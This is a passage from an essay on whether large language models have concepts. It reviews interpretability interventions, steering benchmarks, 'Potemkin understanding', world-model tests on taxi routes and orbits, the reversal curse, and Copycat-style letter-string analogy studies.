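The edits show that the answer can depend on an internal state, but not how much it does when nobody interferes, so that part of the objection remains. For Dallas, the graph gives a rough idea because it includes both the shortcut and the two steps, but it is an approximation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* warns that some of the graph's agreement with the interventions is automatic. The researchers hold the earlier layers at values they chose, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight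 on Haiku's final output.

### Steering compared with prompting

Simpler kinds of steering can work better than sparse autoencoder features, as with the language of Llama's replies, and so can prompting. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways of getting Google's Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers while still responding sensibly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the models' activations, and sparse autoencoder features did badly even among those methods.

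If prompting controls a model's answers better than adding a direction to its activations, that is little evidence against the claim that models use internal states, because a prompt also works through the activations. The prompt "mention the Golden Gate Bridge in your answer" gets the model to compute a state involving the bridge, along with everything else a good answer needs, such as where to mention it. Adding one direction at every token is cruder, so the prompt will tend to produce the better answer.

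AxBench does weaken a more specific claim, that the features autoencoders find are the units the model works with. If they were, changing them should produce cleaner effects than it does. The Othello and Dallas results don't depend on that claim. Researchers found Othello-GPT's board representation with probes rather than autoencoders, and in the Dallas experiment they changed groups of features together, so a group could represent Texas even if no single feature did.

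### How typical the examples are

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs capture only a small part of what Haiku does. The published cases are the successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined.

The Dallas example is enough to refute the view that language models only ever look up text, but it can't support the claim that models *usually* answer using states that stand for things. The other three quarters aren't evidence that they usually don't, either. A graph can be unreadable because the model relied on a tangle of word associations, but it can also be unreadable because the stand-in had no feature for the thing the model was using, or because the important step happened in the attention pattern,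 which the method doesn't explain.

In July 2026 Anthropic tried a broader intervention that didn't depend on choosing a good example. It deleted a whole class of states from Claude, the "J-space", which the Jacobian lens identifies. According to the Chinese news report *AI开始有意识了吗？* (刘, 2026), Claude still spoke fluently, classified emotions, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from articles about as well as before. But its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summarising and composing than a much smaller intact model.

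Any damage to a model may impair multi-step reasoning first, so the abilities that survived are only a rough control. A better control would be to delete an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activations. Still, the pattern fits the Dallas experiment well, since answering that question in two steps requires an internal state representing Texas, while completing a familiar phrase doesn't. The pattern also suggests that much of what makes a chatbot sound competent, including its fluency, doesn't depend on these internal states.

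## Whether a concept holds steady from one task to the next

When researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer to one question changed. But a concept has to work in more than one task. Someone who knows what a haiku is can define it, distinguish haikus from other poems, write a new one, and notice when a line is a syllable short. It would be hard to credit a model with the concept if it could do only one of these things.

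### Correct definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), when asked to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

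"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to judge whether something was an example of it, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The "potemkin rate", which measures how often a model fails after a correct definition, was 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing.

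The last figure is twice the models' error rate on the judging questions, which was about 28%. The researchers doubled it so that guessing, which would get half of the questions right, would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it mistakenly halves the other two rates too, which the researchers had never doubled.

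The results also varied a lot between subjects. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to produce an example in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to produce an example of a psychological bias. Some of the game theory tasks were hard for reasons mostly unrelated to the concept. One required a table of payoffs with nine outcomes, no repeated numbers, and a set number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Even someone who understood this idea well would need paper and several attempts.

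The judging task on biases used Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these wrong but only 9% of the game theory questions, where the right answers are much less open to dispute. Some of its errors on the Reddit posts may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

Another test in the same study doesn't require anyone to decide the right answer. Each model produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then was asked in a separate conversation whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 2% for o3-mini, both trained to reason at length. A slightly wrong idea of each concept can't easily explain GPT-4o's result, because a model that applied the same wrong idea consistently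 would have approved its own examples.

However, when o3-mini had to write questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers, it graded about a third of the answers differently from what the researchers expected. In some trials, the researchers had told the model to include a subtle mistake in its answer and then checked whether it caught the mistake when grading. People miss subtle mistakes in things they understand, so this result is weaker evidence of incoherence than GPT-4o's rejection of its own examples.

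### What an exam for people shows about a model

Mancoridis and colleagues' main argument starts from exams. Teachers can't test a student on every possible haiku, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose every student believes that a haiku's syllable pattern is 5-7-5, 5-8-5 or 7-5-7. A single question about the middle line then shows which pattern a student believes.

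In the researchers' notation, an interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses, and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

f ∈ F_h and f = f\* on S together imply f = f\* everywhere.

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if its interpretation matches the correct one, f\*, on the test questions S but not everywhere. For example, it might say that the middle line of a haiku has seven syllables and then write middle lines of other lengths. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people can't, a model that passes an exam designed for people may not understand the subject.

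This seems right, but the researchers go further and treat a correct definition as a keystone, saying that no human would combine the answers GPT-4o gave about the rhyme scheme. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. It also points out that the study had no human comparison group, though its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The researchers' supplementary analysis answers the objection about memorised definitions better than their claim about humans does. They required some correct judgements as well as a correct definition, and the models' performance on further questions improved only modestly.

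If passing a test doesn't mean the same for a model as for a person, failing one may not either. A person who defined a rhyme scheme and then couldn't produce a rhyme would probably have learned the definition by heart. A model might fail for another reason, such as committing to a word before it has planned the rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues have a good case against relying on exam scores, but they can't conclude that a model lacks a concept just because a person who failed in the same way would lack it.

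### Newer models

None of the models in that study is current, but other studies have found gaps between explaining a concept and using it, some of them in newer models. *CORE* (2025) asked models to describe the concept behind a mathematics exercise they had failed, and most of the time they described it accurately. GPT-4o, for example, could state the rational root theorem. The theorem says that if a fraction p/q in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient, as with the solution 3/2 to the equation 2x − 3 = 0. But when a problem swapped the numerator and the denominator, GPT-4o answered as if they had not been swapped.

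*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that can explain how to compare decimals such as 9.9 and 9.11 but can't reliably compare them. Models show a similar gap when reasoning about what other people know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about characters' mental states with questions that require applying the answer, such as predicting what a character will do. On one benchmark, models scored between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. Extra help in the prompt or further training narrowed the gap. This suggests that models sometimes failed to use an ability they already had, although further training might also have taught them something new.

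*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on definitions from an international standard. The researchers altered 4,618 of the definitions by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. For example, the standard describes a hyperparameter as a variable that defines the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and the altered version leaves out "of a neural network". The models were much better at rejecting the altered definitions than at accepting the real ones, although the researchers had expected them to recognise the real definitions and miss many of the changes. Most of the models tended to find or invent faults in correct definitions, but Opus 4.6 was too lenient and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it.

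This is the opposite of Hofstadter's test, in which GPT-3 objected too little. Neither test separates a model's readiness to object from its ability to see what is wrong. Odd wording also gives away some of the altered definitions, such as one that describes an ontology as the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". And an expert might well quibble with a standard's official wording. The study is good evidence that these models are unreliable judges of definitions, but weaker evidence about whether they know what a hyperparameter is.

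Scores can even rank models in the wrong order. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which the later sentences of a text had to mirror the earlier ones in length. Claude 4.7 Opus worked out what this required, drafted, counted and revised, but was one word off in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. Llama 405B repeated its first three sentences in reverse order and got full marks. Claude miscounted, but its written working is much better evidence that it grasped the pattern than Llama's perfect score.

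A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how it reached its answer, though. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that one laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal task. In another study of open models, between 30% and 60% of the steps hardly affected the answer. If a model can write out reasoning it doesn't use, it can presumably do the same with a definition. The same definition can appear in thousands of documents, so a model could have absorbed it from them and learned to judge examples separately.

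Some failures have disappeared. In 2025 Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that this came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The magazine also notes that failures in small open models may not carry over to the leading ones.

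### Good directions from a bad map

In these studies, people had to judge what counted as a correct use of a concept, whereas directions can be checked against a street map without such judgment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi trips through Manhattan. Each trip was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks then generated directions for new trips. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could also read the taxi's position from the activations more than 90% of the time.

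These are the usual signs that a network has learned a map, but the researchers show that legal moves can prove little. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet in more than 99% of positions any column it picks is legal.

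A more demanding test compared pairs of routes that lead to the same corner. If the destination is also the same, the same directions are possible from that corner on, so a network with a proper map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test only 10% of the time, while one trained on random wanderings passed it 50% of the time.

The test is strict, because a network fails if it wrongly accepts even one continuation. A network that judged each continuation correctly 98% of the time would pass a test of 50 continuations only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). But the researchers also reconstructed a map from the directions given by the network trained on wanderings. It included impossible streets, such as some labelled "northwest" that ran east and others that would have to pass above other streets. When the researchers added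 errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors can't explain the network's strange map.

The bad map mattered when the researchers forced detours on the networks. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table shows how often the rest of the trip was still valid.

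| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each token, about 67% of trips (0.99⁴⁰) would have no detour. The first network scored 66%, which is about what it would score if a single detour always made it fail. It had learned to continue good routes but had not learned to recover from a bad turn. The second network's map was also imperfect, but the network could use it from almost anywhere.

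How much structure a network learns therefore depends on its training data, and Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello. A network trained on artificial games did well on their tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at both, presumably because championship games cover only a small fraction of the possible positions.

The researchers also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues allowed exactly the same seatings, it treated the same further statements as possible only 21% of the time. The best model on this measure, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, reached 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the results show that the problem isn't limited to small networks trained only on directions.

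### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton could explain why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could get from the first achievement to the second. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

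F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law, a few examples should have been enough. Its forces were poor even for our own solar system.

The researchers also used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's outputs. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In the formula for one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which has no physical meaning.

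The test was harder than it looks because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions gave the network very little information about that mass, which the formula includes. The comparison network that did recover the law was given the masses. But three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear. A likely factor is that the network didn't need forces to make its predictions. Its planets didn't affect each other, so each followed a fixed ellipse, and a network that had learned to continue ellipses would have predicted everything it saw.

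Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained networks of this kind on new tasks in the same study, the networks made poor use of the board. They tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When one network had to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, so it had learned only as much of the board as it needed to find legal moves.

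That is a fair description of a partial concept, and it is more specific than saying that the network "has a world model" or lacks one. Many people have similar partial concepts. A commuter who has walked the same way to the station for years may get lost when one street is closed, but we would still say that this person has a concept of a street.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

A model can also answer reliably without relying on any single method. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models do simple arithmetic and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as a number being within a certain range, and each makes some answers more likely. For 47 + 38, one rule might favour answers between 80 and 90 because of the sizes of the two numbers, and another might favour answers ending in 5 because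 the numbers end in 7 and 8. Only 85 fits both rules, although neither rule carries out the full addition.

Adding with a few rules that apply to thousands of problems is different from looking up stored sums in a table, and also from the method of the small network that learned to add with trigonometry, where one rule covered every case. Whether a model that adds this way has the concept of addition depends on which numbers the rules cover. If they cover every pair it is given, the model will behave as if it had one general method, but if they stop at three digits, it will fail on longer numbers that a person could add with a pencil.

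### Facts that work in only one direction

Anyone who learns that Ruth is Ana's mother can also say who Ruth's daughter is. Language models often can't reverse facts they learned in training this way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they can name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the problem in 2023 and named it the "reversal curse".

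The way models learn explains why this happens. Training on "Ana's mother is Ruth" raises the probability of "Ruth" after "Ana's mother is". In a single consistent set of beliefs, the two directions would be linked by Bayes' theorem,

P(Ana | Ruth) = P(Ruth | Ana) × P(Ana) / P(Ruth),

but nothing in training forces the weights to respect this. Raising one probability can leave the other where it was.

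The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights. If the sentence about Ana and Ruth is in the prompt, models can usually turn it around, so they can make the inference and fail only to retrieve the stored fact. This makes the failure weaker evidence against a concept of motherhood than it looks, even though anyone who has that concept knows that a mother has a child. People have a milder version of this problem. Most can say which letter comes after Q much faster than which comes before it, and they have no trouble with the concept of "before".

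Researchers have since reduced the reversal curse by also training models on text in reverse order, so that the models learn both directions. The underlying failure remains, because a model that could infer the reverse itself wouldn't need the reversed text. But Vafa and colleagues mention research in which models inferred a fact from information scattered across their training data and then used it in other tasks. Models evidently infer some things from their training data and miss others that seem much easier.

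### Whether the categories agree

A concept should also relate to other concepts in a stable way. If somebody thinks a turtle is more like a tortoise than a hammer, this should come out however one asks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this on GPT-3, the model Hofstadter had written about. They chose 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools, and worked out how similar the 30 things were in three ways:

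- **Features:** list the properties of each thing, then check every property against every thing.
- **Triplets:** say which of two things is more like a third.
- **Ratings:** rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7.

Each method gives a set of distances between the 30 things, and the researchers compared the sets in pairs to see how much of the variation in one could be explained by the other. For people, the three comparisons gave 96%, 84% and 72%, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. For GPT-3, features and triplets agreed fairly well, at 72%, but the ratings explained less than half of the variation in either.

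GPT-3's feature lists closely matched people's, accounting for 89% of the variation in them. So it had absorbed, or worked out, a good deal about how reptiles and tools differ. But its arrangement of these concepts changed when the question changed. Suresh and colleagues suggest that its concepts may have no stable "core", because such a model computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text.

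That goes a bit beyond the evidence. The human ratings averaged ten people's answers, which removes a lot of noise. GPT-3 may also have been worst at rating similarity on a scale of 1 to 7, regardless of what it knew about the things it was rating. Half of those things were animals and half were tools, so anyone who could tell the two apart would produce fairly high agreement between tasks. This makes GPT-3's low agreement more striking, but it also means that the high human agreement is little evidence of how consistently people make finer distinctions.

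Newer models still give some answers that people don't. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested words like "this" and "that", which contrast something near with something far. People answered that both the near and the far option applied only about 0.5% of the time, whereas models often chose "all of the above". The models may not grasp the contrast, or they may have picked up a habit from multiple-choice exams, where "all of the above" is often right. Asking the same questions without that option would help distinguish between these explanations.

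### People are inconsistent too

Many arguments from patchy performance assume that people apply their concepts consistently. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this by giving 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder, but fewer than 1% did when the problem was about a stew instead of coffee.

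After Ali turned around, people were also better at saying where Chicago was in relation to Ali than where a painting was. They were twice as likely to think that an empty teapot had made a table wet as that an empty jar had. The models tended to find the same problems hard. A second group of people, who saw the same problem twice, tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd one. Mancoridis and colleagues had said that humans wouldn't show this gap between defining a concept and using it reliably.

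Overall, people got 71% of the problems right, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. It makes more sense to accept that a person or model can have a concept and still use it inconsistently, because otherwise these results would suggest that people have a weaker grasp of tables and stoves than GPT-5.2 does.

The researchers then examined the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, in 15 of the open models. Some heads responded to changes that matter to the answer, such as "north" becoming "south", and others to changes that shouldn't matter, such as "painting" becoming "mountain". Switching off the second kind made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the first kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models mostly reason about everyday events by matching patterns.

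Part of this result is unsurprising, because people's errors depended on irrelevant details, so the heads that respond to such details were likely to make the models resemble people. But switching off those heads also did more damage to the models' accuracy, which the study's design didn't guarantee. The models also had heads that don't respond to irrelevant details. The researchers say that their results don't rule out genuine world models in LLMs, and that people can step back from a mistake and recognize it.

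Beckmann and Queloz expect this kind of mixture. They think researchers should ask which mechanisms handle a given task, rather than how well LLMs understand things in general. A model might judge a rhyme with a general mechanism and write one with a crude shortcut. This explains uneven performance, but it could also excuse any failure, since one can always blame a shortcut. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a reasonable limit on such excuses. A failure counts as evidence that a model lacks a capacity unless another explanation is at least as good and is plausible in that particular case.

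### Telling a partial concept from none

The kinds of mistakes a model makes are more informative than their number. Somebody who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will define haikus wrongly, write them wrongly and reject correct ones, all in the same way. That person has a mistaken concept of a haiku. If a model's errors have nothing to do with each other from task to task, there is less reason to think that one concept lies behind them. A simple measure is

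P(same mistake in task B | mistake in task A) − P(that mistake in task B),

with tasks chosen so that difficulty alone wouldn't produce a link. A clearly positive result would suggest that the two tasks share something. GPT-4o's disagreement with its own examples points the other way, while o3-mini's near-perfect agreement is what a single concept would produce, whether or not that concept was correct.

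It also matters what makes the mistakes go away. Claude would presumably stop miscounting words if it had a program to count them, without any change in its idea of the task. If a model predicts a character's behaviour better when the prompt reminds it what the character knows, it can evidently use that knowledge but doesn't always do so. A reminder would not have helped the taxi network after a detour, because it had never learned where most of the wrong streets led. Mistakes caused by irrelevant wording are weaker evidence than they seem, since people make them too. They are stronger evidence if the model keeps making them after it has had time to reflect and has stated the relevant rule.

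Learning a new task is probably the hardest of these tests to pass by accident. A person who understands Othello can learn in a minute to say which player has more discs along the edge. If a network needs thousands of examples to learn this, the representation of the board it uses to choose moves isn't available for other tasks.

Researchers could test this directly in large models by combining behavioural tests with interventions. They could find the state that is active when a model defines a haiku, replace it with the one for a limerick, and check whether the model also changes how it judges and writes poems. Swapping France for China, which changed several answers at once, was a small experiment of this kind. Mancoridis and colleagues looked only at what models wrote, so their results can't show whether a model that defines a rhyme scheme and then fails to rhyme has two unconnected abilities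 or one concept that it uses badly.

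## Analogy and flexible use of concepts

Someone who knows what a shadow is can work out that a "snow shadow" is the patch of green left under a tree after a snowfall, even if they have never heard the phrase. For Hofstadter, stretching a concept to fit new cases like this is most of what a concept does. But a model could define, judge and write haikus without ever having to stretch a concept in this way.

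### A concept as a package of analogies

In *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter writes that "a concept is a package of analogies", and "shadow" is one of his main examples. The desert east of Oregon's Cascade mountains lies in a rain shadow. A young swimmer whose mother competed in the Olympics may be in her mother's shadow. A war casts a shadow over later generations because the people it killed had no more children. None of these shadows involves light, but in each case an obstacle blocks something that flows, so less of it reaches the far side.

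Hofstadter thinks that even calling something a chair relies on analogy, because no new chair exactly matches the earlier ones. The categories don't need sharp boundaries or simple definitions. Watching the 1998 World Cup on Italian television, he noticed that the commentators used *suggerimenti* ("suggestions") for passes that seemed to invite a goal. He suspected that Italian fans would agree on the clear cases and differ on the doubtful ones, as people do with "chair".

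This may sound circular, since an analogy seems to need concepts. But Hofstadter's Fluid Analogies Research Group (FARG) draws no distinction between a concept and the memory of a single event, according to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*. A child who remembers one dog already has something to compare the next dog with, and the concept grows from there.

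It is harder to explain why people extend a concept to some things and not to others. Any two things are alike in some respect, but people don't call an empty petrol tank a shadow, and a theory of flexible concepts needs to account for such limits. Hofstadter acknowledges that his view may be "overly ambitious". He and Melanie Mitchell, then a graduate student in his laboratory, tried to explain these limits with a computer program.

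### How Copycat gets from "successor" to "predecessor"

The Copycat program solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Most people say ijl, because they read the rule as "replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet". Another possible answer is ijd, which follows the rule "replace the last letter with d". Mitchell (2001) remarks in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* that people who truly preferred ijd would probably not have survived in the Pleistocene.

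The best-known puzzle is harder. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Z has no next letter. Many people go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya, but Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat an alphabet that doesn't wrap around because they wanted to study how people get out of a dead end. People also suggest xy, xyd and xyy. Wyz strikes many of them as a real insight, even if they didn't think of it themselves.

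Copycat has a network of concepts, called the Slipnet, in which related concepts are linked. "Successor" and "predecessor" are linked as opposites, as are "rightmost" and "leftmost", and "first" and "last". Each concept has an activation, a number for how relevant it currently seems. A link also has a resistance, which determines how hard it is for one concept to replace the other. For a link between opposites,

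resistance ∝ 1 / activation of "opposite",

so doubling the activation of "opposite" halves the resistance. Many small pieces of code, called codelets, propose groupings and matches among the letters, partly at random. A "temperature" controls how random their choices are. It starts high and falls as the codelets build a coherent picture of the puzzle.

The route to wyz goes like this:

1. Codelets find that both abc and xyz run forwards through the alphabet, and they match c with z because each is the rightmost letter.
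2. They describe the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". This can't work for z.
3. Other codelets match a with z, since a is the first letter of the alphabet and z is the last. For this match, "first" has to give way to "last".
4. "Opposite" is now active, so it becomes easier for "rightmost" to give way to "leftmost", and "successor" to "predecessor".
5. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The x turns into w, and the answer is wyz.

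Mitchell calls these replacements conceptual slippages. They explain why concepts don't stretch too far, because "successor" is replaced only when the rest of the puzzle favors a change, and the replacement is a closely related concept.

Copycat's answers vary because of the randomness. Mitchell ran it 1,000 times on the puzzle "If abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become?" It answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. The answer mrrjjjj treats the string as groups of one, two and three letters and lengthens the last group to four. But its average final temperature was lower, at 21 compared with 43 for mrrkkk, so it was the more coherent answer by the program's own measure.

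Copycat does not draw on absorbed text. It has only an alphabet and a few relations, with no information about what the letters look like. But its designers put in every concept by hand, and it starts each puzzle in the same state, so it never learns a new concept.

Solving Copycat's puzzles doesn't show that a program works as Copycat does. Mitchell had criticised a rival program, ACME, for being rigid and having meaningless representations. Burns and Holyoak (1994) replied by giving ACME only the knowledge Copycat had. ACME produced the answers people give most often, as well as some human answers that Copycat could never reach.

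### GPT-3 tries the puzzles

The philosopher David Chalmers was also a student in Hofstadter's laboratory. In July 2020 he reported in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues), that Mitchell had tried the letter-string puzzles on the new model and that it did a reasonable job. For instance, when told that abc becomes abd, it changed iijjkk to iijjll, treating a pair of letters as a single one. Chalmers judged it "not as good as Copycat" but still remarkable, since Copycat had taken years to write and nobody had built GPT-3 for such puzzles.

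Holyoak returned to the subject with a larger test. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) gave a newly written set of letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students'. On a problem that a student had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-3 would have a 64% chance.

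Some of the problems required more than repeating the same change with different letters. For example, the target string might run backwards or have extra letters scattered through it. Each such complication cut GPT-3's odds of success by about half and the students' by about a third. Most of GPT-3's advantage came from the problems with no complications, which need no slippage. But it also did well on problems that went from letters to ordinary words, such as what "cold cool warm" becomes if abc becomes abd. To answer "cold cool hot", one has to apply the idea of a next item to temperatures, which Copycat couldn't have attempted.

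Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a classic problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a single ray strong enough to do it would damage the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 behaved much as people do on this problem. It missed the solution when given the problem alone, but found it after reading a story about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress along several roads. It could also explain which parts of the story corresponded to the doctor, the rays and the tumour. When two irrelevant stories were added, it missed the solution again until the prompt included a suggestion to think about the earlier stories.

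The students were clearly better than GPT-3 at judging which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. GPT-3 also did badly on a problem that researchers had originally set for children, proposing absurd contraptions for moving gumballs between two bowls with household objects. It learned nothing lasting from the general's story either, and went back to its old answer once the story was removed from the prompt.

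The version of GPT-3 in this study came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, several months after Hofstadter's essay, so the result doesn't strictly refute what he wrote about an earlier version. Mitchell's informal test in 2020 is closer to what Hofstadter was criticizing, although it involved far fewer puzzles.

### Changing the alphabet

GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences, because letter-string puzzles have been in print since the 1980s and the ordinary alphabet is common in text. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did badly on most kinds of problem, while people still did well.

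In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version of this test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols. In one alphabet, b and u had swapped places, so changing aucd to auce meant replacing the last letter with the next one in that alphabet. On these simple problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with any changed alphabet and worse still with symbols.

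Lewis and Mitchell (2024) added the harder problems in a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the normal and altered alphabets.

| Complications in the target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
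| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

(GPT-3's score for one complication leaves out the symbol alphabets, which were especially hard, so it is a little flattering.)

People's big advantage was on the problems with no complications. Those problems test whether someone can use "next letter" in an unfamiliar order, which people plainly can, but not whether someone can switch from "successor" to "predecessor". On the problems closer to Copycat's kind of slippage, lower in the table, people got only about a third or a quarter right.

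Another weakness of the scoring is that it accepts only one answer to each problem, although Hofstadter designed the puzzles to have several defensible answers. Webb and colleagues used their own judgement to choose the correct answers, and Lewis and Mitchell kept those choices. When Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of the answers marked wrong, they found that 39% of those from people and 22% of those from GPT-4 were reasonable, because they followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

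The longer study also used grids of numbers with one number missing. GPT-4 got 81% of these right when the gap was at the bottom right, as in the original test, but only 48% when it was somewhere else. People got 72% and 77% right, respectively. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 or to people, so unfamiliar material alone can't explain the failures. When the gap is at the end, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what these models were trained to produce.

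### Webb and colleagues' reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the problems with altered alphabets had tested counting. Finding the letter two places after f in a shuffled alphabet requires locating f in a list and counting along, which language models were bad at. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems by itself, while a version that could write and run programs did about as well as people. When the researchers told this version not to run programs, it solved only 22.5%.

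In an example from an earlier version of Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the model was given a shuffled alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t and had to change kwbf in the way that qahv had changed to qahm. It wrote a program to look up the letters' positions in the alphabet and found that only the last letter had changed, from position 15 to 17. It concluded that the last letter moves two places, and used a second program to turn f into t. The programs only looked up letters and counted positions, while the model worked out the rule without being told that positions mattered.

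This is a good reply. The model turned letters into positions, replacing a strange problem with a familiar one about numbers, which is a common use of analogy. But counting doesn't obviously explain Lewis and Mitchell's results. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in each altered alphabet, it was right at least 99% of the time, and their simple problems hardly needed more counting than that. Still, the puzzles were harder than finding a next letter on request, because the model had to find the rule, apply it and give the answer with no room for working.

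The test with programs was also small, at 120 problems. It shows that GPT-4 could apply a rule to an alphabet it had never seen if it had help with the counting. None of the problems had complications, so the test did not measure how well the model could revise a rule that no longer fitted.

All these scores are out of date. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell finished their experiments, which included no models trained to reason at length. Such models did much better on other altered tasks, as o1 did with unusual acronyms.

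### Puzzles made of coloured squares

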